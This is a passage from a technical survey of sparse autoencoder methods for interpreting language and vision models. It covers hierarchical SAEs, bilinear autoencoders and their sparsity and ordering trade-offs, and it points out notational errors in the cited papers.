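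Monosemanticity scores were mixed. For latents that respond to both images and text, monosemanticity improved at all four layers, even on text, which the penalties do not affect directly. For latents that respond only to images, it fell at three of the four layers, and these latents became much more common. At layer 10, their share rose from 19% to 50%, while their monosemanticity fell from 0.487 to 0.445. The image scores also depend partly on the regions, because the researchers chose each latent's example images by how strongly it fired and how well its active patches matched a region.

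## Arranging latents in a hierarchy

The latents in a block share a feature, but none of them is more general than the rest. Concepts often differ in generality. For example, every corgi is a dog, and every dog is an animal. If a dictionary linked each general latent to its more specific ones, a reader could start from a few general latents and look up the specific ones only where they matter. Since 2025, researchers have built several SAEs that learn these links during training.

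### What makes one latent the parent of another

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) defines a parent as representing a general property and a child as representing something more specific within its scope. The presence of the child typically implies the presence of the parent, but not the reverse. The child need not be a kind of the parent. For example, a tennis racket counts as a child of tennis because it is a specific aspect of tennis.

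Grouping latents doesn't rank one above another. Latents for Monday and Tuesday may share a block, but neither implies the other. A global order does rank latents, but the ranking doesn't depend on their meaning. In an Ordered SAE, latent 20 might detect dogs and latent 500 might detect French text. Latent 500 contributes less to the reconstruction, but it isn't a more specific version of latent 20.

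How often latents fire together is only a partial test of the definition. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show a dog. Ten of these show a corgi, and another ten carry the watermark of a photographer who takes pictures only of dogs. Both sets contain only dog photographs, and each makes up 10% of them. Latents for the corgi and the watermark would therefore have the same co-firing statistics with the dog latent, but only the corgi latent is its child.

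Absorption causes the opposite mistake. If the dog latent has stopped firing on corgis, it never fires together with the corgi latent, even though "dog" is still the parent concept of "corgi".

### A small autoencoder under each general latent

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduced the hierarchical SAE (H-SAE), which builds parent and child latents into its architecture. The design follows a finding by Park and colleagues that language models represent "corgi" as the vector for "dog" plus a second vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The second vectors for the different breeds are the corners of a shape in a low-dimensional subspace that belongs to "dog".

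The H-SAE therefore has a TopK SAE at the top level, and each of its latents has a tiny SAE of its own with 16 or 64 sublatents. It processes an activation vector a as follows:

1. The top-level encoder keeps the 32 strongest latents.
2. For each of these, a matrix Vⱼ projects a into a space of four dimensions, or eight if there are 64 sublatents.
3. The latent's own small SAE, Sⱼ, works in this space and keeps only its strongest sublatent.
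4. A matrix Uⱼ maps the result back to the full space, and the decoder adds it to the top-level latent's contribution.

The reconstruction is the sum, over the active top-level latents, of

zⱼdⱼ + UⱼSⱼ(Vⱼa)

A sublatent can fire only when its parent does. Each active parent selects exactly one sublatent, even if none is relevant. In the examples Muchane and colleagues show, irrelevant sublatents usually had activations close to zero.

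Only the small SAEs of active latents run, which saves most of the computation. Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, so a top-level encoder with 16,384 latents needs about 38 million multiplications per input. Running 32 small SAEs with 16 sublatents each adds about 0.6 million. A flat encoder with the same total of 278,528 latents would need about 640 million.

The loss includes the full reconstruction error plus 0.1 times the error when only the top-level latents are used. The second term is a prefix loss like those of a Matryoshka SAE, and it encourages top-level latents that are meaningful on their own. Two smaller penalties discourage overlap between top-level latents and discourage large activations, respectively. In tests on the model's vocabulary vectors, neither penalty seemed necessary for interpretable latents, but the overlap penalty kept the number of dead latents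 low.

Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. At each top-level dictionary size, the H-SAE reconstructed activations better than an ordinary TopK SAE and did less damage to the model's predictions. However, the H-SAE can have 64 active latents per input, counting sublatents, while the ordinary SAE has 32. Specifying one of 16 sublatents takes only 4 bits, compared with 14 bits for one of 16,384 latents, but a reader still has up to twice as many latents to look up.

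The H-SAE had less absorption than ordinary SAEs in the first-letter task, and its absorption grew more slowly with dictionary size. It also had fewer duplicate latents for the same concept in different languages. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. English and French shared about 3.8 of these latents in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the ordinary SAE, with similar gains for the other language pairs.

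The evidence that the sublatents form sensible hierarchies consists mostly of examples. A latent for question words has sublatents for "what", "where" and "who", which fits the definition well. A latent for marriage has sublatents for engagement and divorce, which are related to marriage but do not imply that anyone is married. Muchane and colleagues did not report automated interpretability scores because they consider such scores misleading for abstract latents.

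Grandien and colleagues tested an H-SAE on image embeddings, with much less favourable results. They measured how specific a latent is by its monosemanticity score, the similarity of the images that activate it. Children should score higher than their parents, but in the H-SAE almost none did. This may be partly due to the measure, which rescales each latent's lowest activation to zero. Sublatents in the original H-SAE can have slightly negative activations, in which case the rescaling would give weight to images on which they are inactive. The test also used only 361 top-level latents, far fewer than the language-model versions. Still, forcing children to fire only with their parents evidently does not make them more specific versions of their parents.

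### Coverage and its false positives

A common way to look for parent and child latents in an ordinary SAE is to compute coverage, the share of inputs that activate the child on which the parent also fires. If coverage is above some threshold, the two count as a pair. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) gives examples of two ways this fails.

A latent that fires very often covers many others by default. In an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, one latent fired on 20% of tokens and had no discernible meaning. It perfectly covered many interpretable latents, but its atom was poorly aligned with the concepts detected by the ten latents it covered best.

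Coverage also counts very weak activations. For example, a latent for time fired on words such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week, and three latents qualified as its children. Two responded to narrower time expressions, but the third responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", on which the time latent fired only weakly.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to detect the inputs on which the child fires and take the probe's direction, d*, as the true direction of the child's concept. The score for a pair with atoms d_p (parent) and d_c (child) is

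min(d* · d_p, d* · d_c)

It is high only if both atoms point partly along the concept. For the political latent, the parent's alignment was low, so the pair failed.

The new alignment condition cannot replace coverage. For a latent that detects "Monday", the time latent's atom had the third-highest alignment with the probe. The second-highest belonged to a latent for number prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly". Alignment alone would make the prefix latent a better parent than the time latent, although it is unrelated to weekdays.

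The two conditions together do not fully capture the definition. In the photograph example, suppose a corgi has the activation r + c and a watermarked dog has r + w, where r, c and w are perpendicular unit vectors for dog, corgi and watermark. If the probe points along the typical activation, the dog–corgi and dog–watermark pairs both have a score of 0.71 and perfect coverage. The reconstruction condition rules out parents that contribute little to the child's inputs, but it can't rule out an unrelated concept that always occurs with a strong parent.

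### How a Tree SAE learns its links

A Tree SAE divides one dictionary into layers. Each latent in a later layer has one parent in an earlier layer or is attached to an imaginary root. A gate sets the child to zero whenever its parent is inactive, which guarantees perfect coverage for every parent and child.

Training encourages the reconstruction condition using Matryoshka prefix losses, with one prefix ending at each layer. Cao and colleagues prove, for a single concept and two nearly perpendicular atoms, that this pulls the parent's atom towards the child's concept. If p and c are the cosines between the concept and the parent's and child's atoms, the lowest error with both latents is about 1 − p² − c². This is zero however the concept is divided between the two atoms. The error with the parent alone is 1 − p², so adding it to the loss favours a larger p.

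This pull can go too far, because the total loss is lowest at p = 1, where the parent alone represents the child's concept and the child does nothing. The reconstruction score there is zero. In a real SAE, the parent also has to reconstruct inputs that contain its other children, which should stop it from specialising in one of them.

A fixed tree would leave many latents dead, because a child can't fire often if its parent rarely does. Training therefore periodically moves dead children to new parents. It adds up the loss on the inputs where each parent fires and assigns children one at a time to the parent with the most loss per child. If three parents have losses of 12, 5 and 2 and there are four children to place, they get three, one and none. The assignment doesn't depend on what the latents mean, so a moved child has to learn something that fits its new parent.

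In one test with four layers, moving children this way reduced the share of dead latents in the third layer from 8% to almost zero. That test also applied an auxiliary loss to every layer to revive dead latents. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues applied this loss only to the first layer, which improved reconstruction but left more dead latents than in other SAEs.

The main experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents and between 32 and 80 active per input. Cao and colleagues compared Tree SAEs with TopK SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs and matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left over:

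- Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar rates of absorption and feature splitting, both well below those of TopK SAEs.
- Tree SAEs reconstructed activations better than TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, but matching pursuit SAEs were better still.
- Automated interpretability scores were about the same for Tree and Matryoshka SAEs.
- Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they were not duplicates of one another.

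The test of the hierarchy used 100 sampled parents and a probe trained for each child. A parent-child pair passed if both atoms were among the five in the dictionary best aligned with the child's probe. Far more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in the other kinds of SAE, although some pairs in Tree SAEs also failed. The test favours Tree SAEs because it checks the condition their training was meant to satisfy.

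Cao and colleagues also searched the same Tree SAEs for pairs of latents using firing statistics and ignoring the tree. These pairs passed almost as often as the tree's own pairs, so most of the advantage seems to come from the latents that training produces, and less from the explicit list of links.

### Linking dictionaries of different sizes

*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan et al., 2026) also calls its method a hierarchical SAE, but it works differently. Four JumpReLU SAEs, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, are trained side by side. Each reconstructs the activation on its own, and each latent can have one parent in the next smaller dictionary. Broad latents tend to split as a dictionary grows, and the parent links record which latents came from which.

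Every 5,000 training steps, each latent gets the parent whose encoder vector is most similar to its own, except for the 20% with the weakest matches, which get none. Similarity is a reasonable way to choose parents here because the corgi latent has to reconstruct the whole activation r + c without a dog latent, so its atom includes r. In a Tree SAE, the outputs of parent and child are added, so the child only has to contribute c. Cao and colleagues found that the atoms of perfectly covered pairs were almost perpendicular, so atom similarity would be a poor way to choose parents there.

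Two changes to training strengthen the links. The first adds a term to the loss for each parent with children:

0.01 × ‖parent's contribution − sum of its children's contributions‖²

The second change randomly replaces a parent's contribution with the sum of its children's contributions 5% of the time. The printed formula swaps the two probabilities by mistake and would make the replacement 95% of the time.

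The added loss term conflicts slightly with the purpose of having children. If the dog latent contributes r and the corgi latent contributes r + c, the difference is c, so the penalty discourages the very part that makes the child more specific. Luo and colleagues found that giving this term too much weight worsened reconstruction. At 0.01 there was almost no cost, as the results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B show. Each cell gives the linked SAEs first and independently trained ones second:

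| Latents | Variance explained | Mean absorption |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61.2% / 61.3% | 1.7% / 1.2% |
| 4,096 | 65.1% / 65.1% | 1.9% / 2.6% |
| 8,192 | 68.5% / 68.4% | 4.9% / 9.9% |
| 16,384 | 71.0% / 71.2% | 7.8% / 15.6% |

Luo and colleagues reduced absorption without setting out to. They note that Matryoshka SAEs also reduce it, but they do not test what causes the reduction in their own case.

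Child latents often fire without their parents. In the same layer, parents fired on an average of 77% of the inputs that activated their children, compared with 66% when Luo and colleagues linked independent SAEs after training. In Qwen3-4B, the figures were 35% and 31%. Luo and colleagues do not know whether the method causes the low figures or some activations have no hierarchy.

A language model also judged 5,000 pairs of latents from example texts that activated them, and it identified a parent-child relation more often in the jointly trained SAEs. One tree starts with a latent for time, which divides into daily and longer timescales. The daily branch then divides into "today" and "tonight", the word "day", and parts of the day such as morning and afternoon.

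### Parents that weaken when their children are strong

Grandien and colleagues also compared several SAEs that have no explicit links, using embeddings from three vision models. After training, they built a graph for each SAE by linking latents with high coverage, then tested the graph on other images. Even in a plain TopK SAE, many latents formed sensible hierarchies, but most of these hierarchies had only two levels.

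The exception was the method of Zaigrajew and colleagues, which nests the number of active latents rather than the size of the dictionary. Its graphs for CLIP had between five and six levels on average. In one, a latent for birds leads to one for chickens, which leads to roosters, hens and eggs.

When a parent latent and its child were both active, their activation strengths were often poorly correlated. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, because a stronger child activation seems to weaken the parent's without reducing it to zero. They found it even in Matryoshka SAEs and the H-SAE, and suggest that preventing it might require less sparse codes.

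Geometry could explain some of this. If embeddings have a fixed length of one and the parent and child atoms are perpendicular, the squares of their activations must add up to one. The parent's activation then falls whenever the child's rises, even when the SAE has learned both features correctly.

### Concepts with several parents

A tree allows each latent only one parent, but many concepts have more. A guide dog is both a dog and an aid for blind people. A racket may be for tennis or for squash. The problem takes a different form in each method:

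- In a Tree SAE, a racket latent under tennis can't fire in a text about squash unless the tennis latent fires too. Covering both sports may take two racket latents.
- In an H-SAE, the same concept may need a sublatent under each parent, because every small SAE has its own sublatents.
- In the linked SAEs of Luo and colleagues, suppose the guide-dog latent belongs to "dog". On guide dogs, the latent for aids is active but its own children may not be, so the added loss term encourages it to stop firing. This is similar to absorption, although the small weight on the term limits the effect.

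None of these researchers offers a full answer. Luo and colleagues let some latents go without a parent, and parents then matched their children's firing better than when every latent was forced into the tree. This helps with concepts that have no good parent, but it doesn't help with concepts that have two. The root of a Tree SAE has the same limitation. Cao and colleagues suggest a softer gate to reduce dead latents, and this gate might also let a racket latent fire without its usual parent.

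The H-SAE comes closest, because an input can activate several top-level latents, each with its own sublatent. In the test on vocabulary vectors, "Chicago" activated a latent for cities and another for US states, and the states latent had an active sublatent for the Midwest. The code for the word combines two branches of the hierarchy, but no single latent for Chicago belongs to both.

Grandien and colleagues avoid the restriction by letting a latent in their graphs have any number of parents. The number of links in these graphs suggests that this matters. A tree with 2,120 latents can have at most 2,119 links, but the graph for a TopK SAE on CLIP had about 3,011 with the same number of latents, even after they removed links that merely skipped a level. Latents with at least one parent therefore had at least 1.4 parents on average.

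These links come from coverage alone, so some could be as spurious as the one between time and political parties. Others reflect associations the network did learn but are surprising to a reader. For example, one latent in a CLIP graph has both swimming pools and billiards among its children, probably because CLIP learned from captions that use the word "pool" for both.

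## Sparsity, order and grouping combined in bilinear autoencoders

Most of the methods so far add either an order or a grouping to a sparse autoencoder. In October 2025, Dooms and Gauderis proposed combining sparsity, order and grouping in the bilinear autoencoder, whose latents are quadratic functions of the activation vector. They trained it with sparsity alone, with either order or grouping added, and with all three, so their experiments provide some evidence on how the properties affect one another.

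### A latent as a product of two projections

An SAE latent takes the dot product of the activation vector with one direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. A bilinear latent takes the dot products with two directions, l and r, and multiplies them:

zⱼ = (lⱼ · a)(rⱼ · a)

The design comes from gated linear units, which are common in language models. These units multiply two linear functions of the input, usually after applying a nonlinear function to one of them. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) found that layers without the nonlinear function still perform competitively and are much easier to analyse.

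Unlike a ReLU latent, a bilinear latent can be negative, has no sharp threshold, and takes the same value for a and −a.

The autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of activation coordinates, aᵢaⱼ, instead of the activation vector itself. In Qwen3-0.6B, the language model used in the main experiments, the activation vector has 1,024 coordinates, so the table of products has 1,048,576 entries. The autoencoder has 16,384 latents, more than the number of coordinates but far less than the number of products.

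An SAE with more latents than dimensions could learn to copy its input if nothing limited its latents. A bilinear autoencoder can't do this, because it has to discard most of the table even when every latent is active. Its sparsity rule therefore only has to make the latents easier to interpret.

Each latent's atom is now also a table, whose entry in row p and column q is the p-th number in lⱼ times the q-th number in rⱼ. The decoder multiplies each atom by its latent's activation and adds up the results. It uses the same weights as the encoder, and Dooms and Gauderis found that separate decoder weights made almost no difference.

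### An example in two dimensions

Take a = (2, 1), whose products are a₁² = 4, a₁a₂ = a₂a₁ = 2 and a₂² = 1. Suppose the autoencoder has three latents:

| | l | r | Activation | Entry that the decoder fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 × 2 = 4 | a₁² |
| Latent 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 × 1 = 1 | a₂² |
| Latent 3 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 × 1 = 2 | a₁a₂ |

The decoder gets three of the four entries right and leaves a₂a₁ at zero, so the squared error is 2² = 4. A fourth latent, with latent 3's l and r swapped, would make the reconstruction exact.

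The vector (−2, −1) has the same products as (2, 1) and gives the same activations. Even a perfect reconstruction therefore determines the activation vector only up to its sign. Researchers test SAEs by putting their output back into the language model. This is harder with a bilinear autoencoder because they would first have to extract a vector from the reconstructed table and then choose its sign.

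### The kernel trick

Each training batch contains 64 sequences of 256 tokens. Storing a reconstructed table for each of these 16,384 tokens would take about 17 billion numbers. Dooms and Gauderis avoid this by expanding the squared error, much as in the earlier calculation for prefix losses:

error = Σᵢ Σⱼ Kᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ − 2 Σⱼ zⱼ² + ‖a‖⁴

where Kᵢⱼ = (lᵢ · lⱼ)(rᵢ · rⱼ).

The first term is the squared size of the reconstruction, where the kernel matrix K contains the overlap between each pair of atoms. The second term measures the match between the reconstruction and the target. It is simple because the decoder shares the encoder's weights, so the match between atom j and the table of products is zⱼ. The third term is the squared size of the target.

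In the example, the atoms don't overlap, so K has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The activations are 4, 1 and 2, and the squared length of a is 5. The formula gives 21 − 42 + 25 = 4, the same error as before, without building either table.

The computation still grows with the square of the number of latents. But for 16,384 latents and 1,024 coordinates, evaluating the first term takes about 1/64 as many multiplications as building the reconstructed table. The simplest version trained in about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card.

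### What the weights show without any data

Any weighted sum of bilinear latents is another quadratic function, with its own table of coefficients. Adding latents 1 and 2 gives a₁² + a₂², which is constant on every circle around the origin. Subtracting latent 2 from latent 1 gives a₁² − a₂², which is positive wherever |a₁| > |a₂|. A sum of ReLU latents has no such single formula, because different latents are active in different regions of the space.

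The eigenvectors of the coefficient table (made symmetric if necessary) are perpendicular directions along which the function is a plain multiple of a square. For latent 3, these directions are the two diagonals. If u = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and v = (a₁ − a₂)/√2, then

a₁a₂ = ½u² − ½v²

The latent therefore responds positively along one diagonal and negatively along the other. The eigenvalues, ½ and −½, give the strength of each response. In a space with 1,024 dimensions, the same calculation finds the few directions that matter most to a latent or a combination of latents. Pearce and colleagues applied it to the weights of image classifiers and language models, and found that a small number of directions often accounted for much of the structure.

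The weights determine how a latent responds to every possible vector, but not which vectors the language model produces. To learn what a latent represents, researchers still have to look at text that activates it.

### How the three properties enter

To encourage sparsity, Dooms and Gauderis compute the Hoyer density of each latent over all the tokens in a batch. The density is low if the latent responds strongly to only a few tokens. They multiply the density by a weight α and add it to the reconstruction error. Their printed loss sums the densities over latents, while their pseudocode averages them. The average fits their values of α, which run from 0 to 1, because a sum over 16,384 latents would far outweigh the reconstruction error, which they scale to the same range.

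*Bilinear Autoencoders*, a short summary of the work by Dooms and Gauderis, states that this penalty avoids dead latents altogether. Having no ReLU probably helps too. A bilinear latent is exactly zero only when the activation vector is perpendicular to l or r, so it gets a gradient on almost every input.

To order the latents, the bilinear autoencoders are trained on the sum of the prefix losses for every number of latents, with equal weights. This is easy to combine with the kernel trick because it only multiplies the existing terms by constants.

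To group latents, the autoencoder has a bottleneck between the encoder and the decoder. A matrix turns the 16,384 latents into 2,048 mixtures, and its transpose turns the mixtures back into 16,384 values for the decoder. Because the decoder receives only information that fits in the 2,048 mixtures, training favors combining latents whose activations are related.

These groups are looser than the blocks of a block-sparse featurizer because a latent can contribute to many mixtures and no rule switches a whole group on or off. The sparsity penalty and the order apply to the latents before mixing, so a mixed autoencoder with a low density can still have mixtures active on most tokens.

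### Matching the penalty to the order

Prefix losses give early latents more weight, so an equal sparsity penalty on every latent would be too strong for the late ones. Dooms and Gauderis therefore recommend scaling the penalty the same way as the reconstruction error.

Their printed formula doesn't do this. With m latents, the penalty is

α Σₖ Σⱼ (m − k) density(zⱼ)

where k and j each run over all the latents. The factor m − k depends only on k, and the density depends only on j. The sum over k is therefore a single number that multiplies every latent's density equally. With three latents, it is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 for the first latent and for the last. With 16,384 latents, it is about 134 million.

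A formula with one index would do what they describe:

α Σⱼ (m − j) density(zⱼ)

Here j has to start at zero. With three latents, the factors are then 3, 2 and 1, proportional to the latents' weights in the reconstruction error (1, ⅔ and ⅓). If j started at one, the last latent would have no penalty.

This is probably a slip in the notation, but it affects how to read one of their results. An equal penalty would favor moving latents that fire on most tokens to the front, where reconstruction counts for more but the penalty stays the same. Finding such latents there would then partly reflect the penalty. The published pseudocode leaves out ordering, so it doesn't show which version they used.

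### Results on Qwen3-0.6B

The main experiments used activations from layer 18. Raising α from 0 to 0.1 lowered the average density from 0.6 to 0.2 without increasing the reconstruction error, but stronger penalties did increase it. In some cases a penalty improved reconstruction, which Dooms and Gauderis take as a sign that the autoencoder is learning naturally sparse features.

The starting density of 0.6 is high. The product of two independent, normally distributed numbers has a density of about 0.63, so the unpenalised latents were hardly more selective than random products would be. If the square of the L1/L2 ratio is taken as the effective number of active tokens, a latent with a density of 0.6 is active on about 36% of the tokens in a batch, and one with a density of 0.2 on about 4%.

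A latent that is effectively active on only four percent of tokens is selective, but describing each token can still take many such latents. If all 16,384 latents had a density of 0.2, about 700 would effectively be active on an average token, compared with the 50 allowed in the baseline TopK SAE. In a separate test, the researchers applied TopK to the bilinear latents and needed more than 500 active latents for competitive reconstructions.

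A mild penalty may reduce density without worsening reconstruction because many sets of bilinear latents can preserve nearly the same part of the table of products, and some of these sets are sparser than others.

Mixing improved the trade-off between density and reconstruction. Mixed autoencoders reconstructed the products better than unmixed ones in all but the first few layers of the model, even though only 2,048 numbers pass through the bottleneck. Each mixture can combine many products, so it can represent much more general quadratic functions than a single latent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the mixing matrix has about as many weights as the rest of the autoencoder.

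The error of a mixed autoencoder fell to 0.14 with more training and twice as many latents. The method also worked on two older models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, though errors were about 20% higher in equivalent set-ups.

Ordering worsened the trade-off. This need not happen in a linear autoencoder, where principal components minimise every prefix loss at once. A bilinear autoencoder is linear in the products of its inputs, so the same would hold if its latents could be any quadratic functions and there were no sparsity penalty. But each latent is a single product of two projections, while the principal components of these input products are usually sums of many such latents. The best latents for short prefixes may therefore differ from the best latents for the full dictionary.

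The training curves are consistent with this. Near the end of training, as the step size shrinks, the ordered autoencoder's reconstruction error rises while its loss keeps falling. Dooms and Gauderis suggest the latents are being reshuffled and that training may struggle to order them.

Even with the strongest penalty, α = 1, about 2% of the latents (some 330) remained dense. Ordering moved these latents to the front of the dictionary, whereas they were spread across it without ordering. Prefix losses favor latents that contribute a lot on average, so the result fits Sun and colleagues' finding that dense latents can be useful. Dooms and Gauderis adjusted the sparsity penalty for position and say the effect therefore doesn't depend on the penalty, but that holds only if they used the corrected formula.

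### Truncation and the comparison with SAEs

To test the benefit of ordering, Dooms and Gauderis measured the reconstruction error for every prefix. They compared the ordered autoencoder with an unordered one whose latents they sorted after training, each time adding the latent that reduced the error most. This is a demanding comparison because the sorting accounts for overlap between latents. The ordered autoencoder still reached low errors with far fewer latents. It is therefore the better choice for a reader who plans to use only the start of the dictionary, although the unordered version reconstructs better with all the latents.

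Comparing bilinear autoencoders with SAEs is harder, because their errors measure different things. If an activation vector and its SAE reconstruction both have length one, and the squared distance between them is s, the squared error in the table of products is

2s − ½s²

The correction raises an SAE error of 0.1 to 0.195. With it, most versions of the bilinear autoencoder had lower errors than a TopK SAE at most layers.

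This doesn't show that bilinear autoencoders describe activations better than the SAE at the same sparsity. Only the SAE had a limit on its active latents, and only the bilinear autoencoders were trained to reconstruct products. Both kinds were trained on at most 16 million tokens, whereas Bussmann and colleagues used 500 million in their main comparison of SAEs.

### Searching for curved features

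Dooms and Gauderis used the mixing matrix to look for groups of latents that might represent a curved feature:

1. They multiplied the mixing matrix by its transpose, which gives a score for how strongly each pair of latents interacts.
2. For each latent, they raised its scores to the fourth power and computed their Hoyer density. A high value means that the latent interacts about equally strongly with several others.
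3. They took the ten strongest latents in a promising group and added them up with weights, which gives one quadratic function.
4. They computed that function's eigenvectors, kept the three most important directions, and projected the most strongly activating tokens onto them.

The first three steps and the choice of directions use only weights. Text is first used when the tokens are projected onto those directions. Because the projection is linear, any curve in the picture must also be present in the model's activations.

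In one group, the first digits of years lie around a circle that is not centred on the origin. In another, uses of "new" form a triangle, with "New York" and "new research" in different places. The researchers inspected about 50 candidates and picked the most interesting. Roughly half showed some nonlinear structure, but the search had favoured latents that interact with several others, so the share among all latents could be quite different.

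They also show the first four latents without hand-picking them. One responds to words such as "world" and "global" on one side of the origin and to "believe" and "think" on the other. They suspect that these concepts share a subspace without any deeper connection. Signed latents had the same problem earlier, since networks may put unrelated features in opposite directions. The problem is worse here because a bilinear latent gives a vector and its opposite the same activation, so the sign can't separate them.

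### The 2026 successor

In May 2026, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* changed both the grouping and the sparsity penalty. Its experiments used Qwen3.5-0.8B. The autoencoder computes 16,384 products, and each of its 8,192 latents is a weighted sum of some of them. Only 0.1% of the entries in the matrix of weights, called the mixing matrix, may be nonzero, an average of about 16 products per latent. This limit applies to the whole matrix, so some latents can use more products than others. Training reaches the limit gradually and keeps the pattern of nonzero entries fixed for the last fifth of the run.

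Grouping now happens inside each latent. The sparse matrix combines the products during training, and the sparsity penalty applies to the combinations. In the 2025 version, a reader had to search the mixing matrix for latents that belong together.

The researchers compared three forms:

| Form | Products in each latent | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | One | Highest |
| Composite | A few, with 0.1% of mixing weights nonzero | Middle |
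| Quadratic | Any number | Lowest |

The researchers found the same ranking in every layer they tested. With the same number of latents, each form includes the one above it as a special case, so its lowest achievable error can't be higher. The size of the gaps is therefore more informative than the ranking, and they conclude that even composite latents miss a good deal of structure. Results on Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with this, although reconstruction was much worse on Llama, whose activation vectors are twice as long.

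The quadratic form reconstructs best but is the hardest to interpret. Its latents typically depend on many directions, whereas five directions capture most of a typical composite latent. Low-dimensional latents emerged only when training required them.

### What one composite latent can represent

According to the 2026 paper, a circle needs only a composite latent with two directions. Such a latent can detect the circle but can't reconstruct the points on it. On a circle of radius 1, a latent equal to a₁² + a₂² is always 1, so it can't distinguish January from July. At best, it can reproduce the average table of products, which leaves half of the squared size unexplained. Unlike the activations of a block of two linear latents, the composite latent's activation doesn't contain the month, though a reader can still recover it by projecting the activation vector onto the latent's two directions.

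The paper also argues that quadratic latents are naturally sparse. It proves that for random unit vectors, (w · a)² > τ is far less likely than w · a > τ. With 1,024 dimensions and τ = ½, the ratio is about 10⁻⁵⁶. But this comparison applies the same threshold to a number and its square. A projection of 0.6 exceeds ½, while its square, 0.36, does not. If the threshold for the square is τ² instead, the quadratic latent fires exactly twice as often as w · a exceeds τ, because it responds to both signs. Squaring also gives no advantage in Hoyer density, which for normally distributed projections is about 0.58 for the square and 0.56 for the ReLU.

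### An offset in the penalty

The new sparsity penalty subtracts a learned offset from each latent's activations before computing their density. For example, if a latent's activations on four tokens are 5, 5, 5 and 9, their density is 0.92. Subtracting an offset of 5 gives 0, 0, 0 and 4, which have a density of 0.

The offset suits curved features. A latent that measures distance from the centre of a sphere may have nearly the same value on most inputs. The original penalty would treat it as dense, while the new one favours it because its value changes on only a few inputs.

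But a low density after this subtraction no longer means that the latent is usually inactive. In the reconstruction formula, the decoder uses the original activations, so the latent in the example contributes to the table on every token. About 10% of the latents published with the paper are dense. This figure cannot be compared with the earlier 2% because the model, latents and penalty all differ.

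### Order after training

The successor dropped the prefix losses and instead ranks latents after training by importance, defined as the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the latent's table of coefficients. This sum is the squared size of the atom and doesn't depend on any data, so a latent with large weights ranks high even if it rarely responds. An order based on prefix losses would account for how much each latent contributes to reconstruction and how much it overlaps with earlier ones.

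Because the 2026 experiments drop the order, the 2025 paper is the only one of the two that tests all three properties together.

### Agreement between autoencoders

Because the latents are linear in the input products, researchers can compare two bilinear autoencoders from their weights alone. Dooms and Gauderis compared the complete maps from the input products to the reconstructed ones. For unordered autoencoders trained with different seeds, these maps were more than 99% similar, while two unrelated maps of this size would be only a few percent similar.

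Individual latents agreed much less. When Dooms and Gauderis matched them one to one across autoencoders with different sparsity penalties, the similarities were 0.5 to 0.6. Overlapping latents lower this measure, so even an autoencoder compared with itself scored only 0.65 to 0.8.

The successor, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, reports above 90% agreement between whole autoencoders with similar sparsity penalties, but 15% to 50% agreement between individual latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary SAEs, where the unstable latents did not recur but their subspace did.

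However, the formula printed for the 90% figure can give 100% similarity for two autoencoders with nothing in common. It compares their kernel matrices, each of which records how the latents of one autoencoder overlap with one another. If no latents overlap and all have the same size, this matrix is the same whatever the latents respond to. The 2025 formula avoids this by comparing the complete maps, so the later formula may be another slip in notation.

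A strict order might make individual latents more reproducible, as it does for principal components. The 2025 paper reports latent-by-latent agreement only for unordered autoencoders, so this remains untested.

### Chosen examples and missing interventions

The main illustrations in both papers are hand-picked. The later paper also has an online viewer for all 8,192 composite latents from one autoencoder, which lets readers check more typical cases. One latent separates "for instance" and "for example" from other uses of "for". Another places "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. The paper also shows six latents from the start of the dictionary, after skipping two dense ones. Two look mostly linear, and the other four consist of clusters.

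The viewer heavily oversamples strongly activating tokens so that the dense cloud near the origin doesn't hide the shape. This makes the shape visible but exaggerates how much of the data belongs to it. A language model wrote short labels for the 20 most important latents, and the researchers did not evaluate those labels.

Neither paper tests whether the language model uses the shapes. One could test this by removing or changing a latent's subspace and measuring the effect on the model's predictions, as Dalili and Mahdavi did for month names. Both papers leave this to future work, and the successor also proposes probing on quadratic latents.

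## Measuring the trade between reconstruction and interpretability

Most results so far compare methods by how much reconstruction accuracy they lose and how much easier their latents become to interpret. Reconstruction error is simple to measure, but interpretability is harder, and every common measure of it can improve without the latents matching the network's features any better.

### Drawing a trade-off curve

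Each trained SAE gives one point on a graph of reconstruction error against L0. To compare methods, researchers train each one at several levels of sparsity and join the points into a curve. One method has a better curve than another if its error is lower at every L0. Comparing methods at only one L0 can be misleading because the curves may cross. For bilinear autoencoders, the graph uses density instead of L0.

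Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) drew such curves for seven types of SAE in *SAEBench*. They trained every type on the same text in the same order, aimed for L0s between 20 and 640, and measured reconstruction by the language-model loss recovered. They also compared SAEs of equal dictionary size. This matters because an unlimited dictionary could give every activation its own latent and reconstruct everything exactly with an L0 of 1, even though each latent would only restate one input.

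Two ordinary dictionaries can also share a point on the graph although one is clearly worse. In the red and crimson example, where the activations are r and r + c, a clean dictionary has the atoms r and c. A partly absorbed one has r and m, where m is 0.8r + c scaled to length one:

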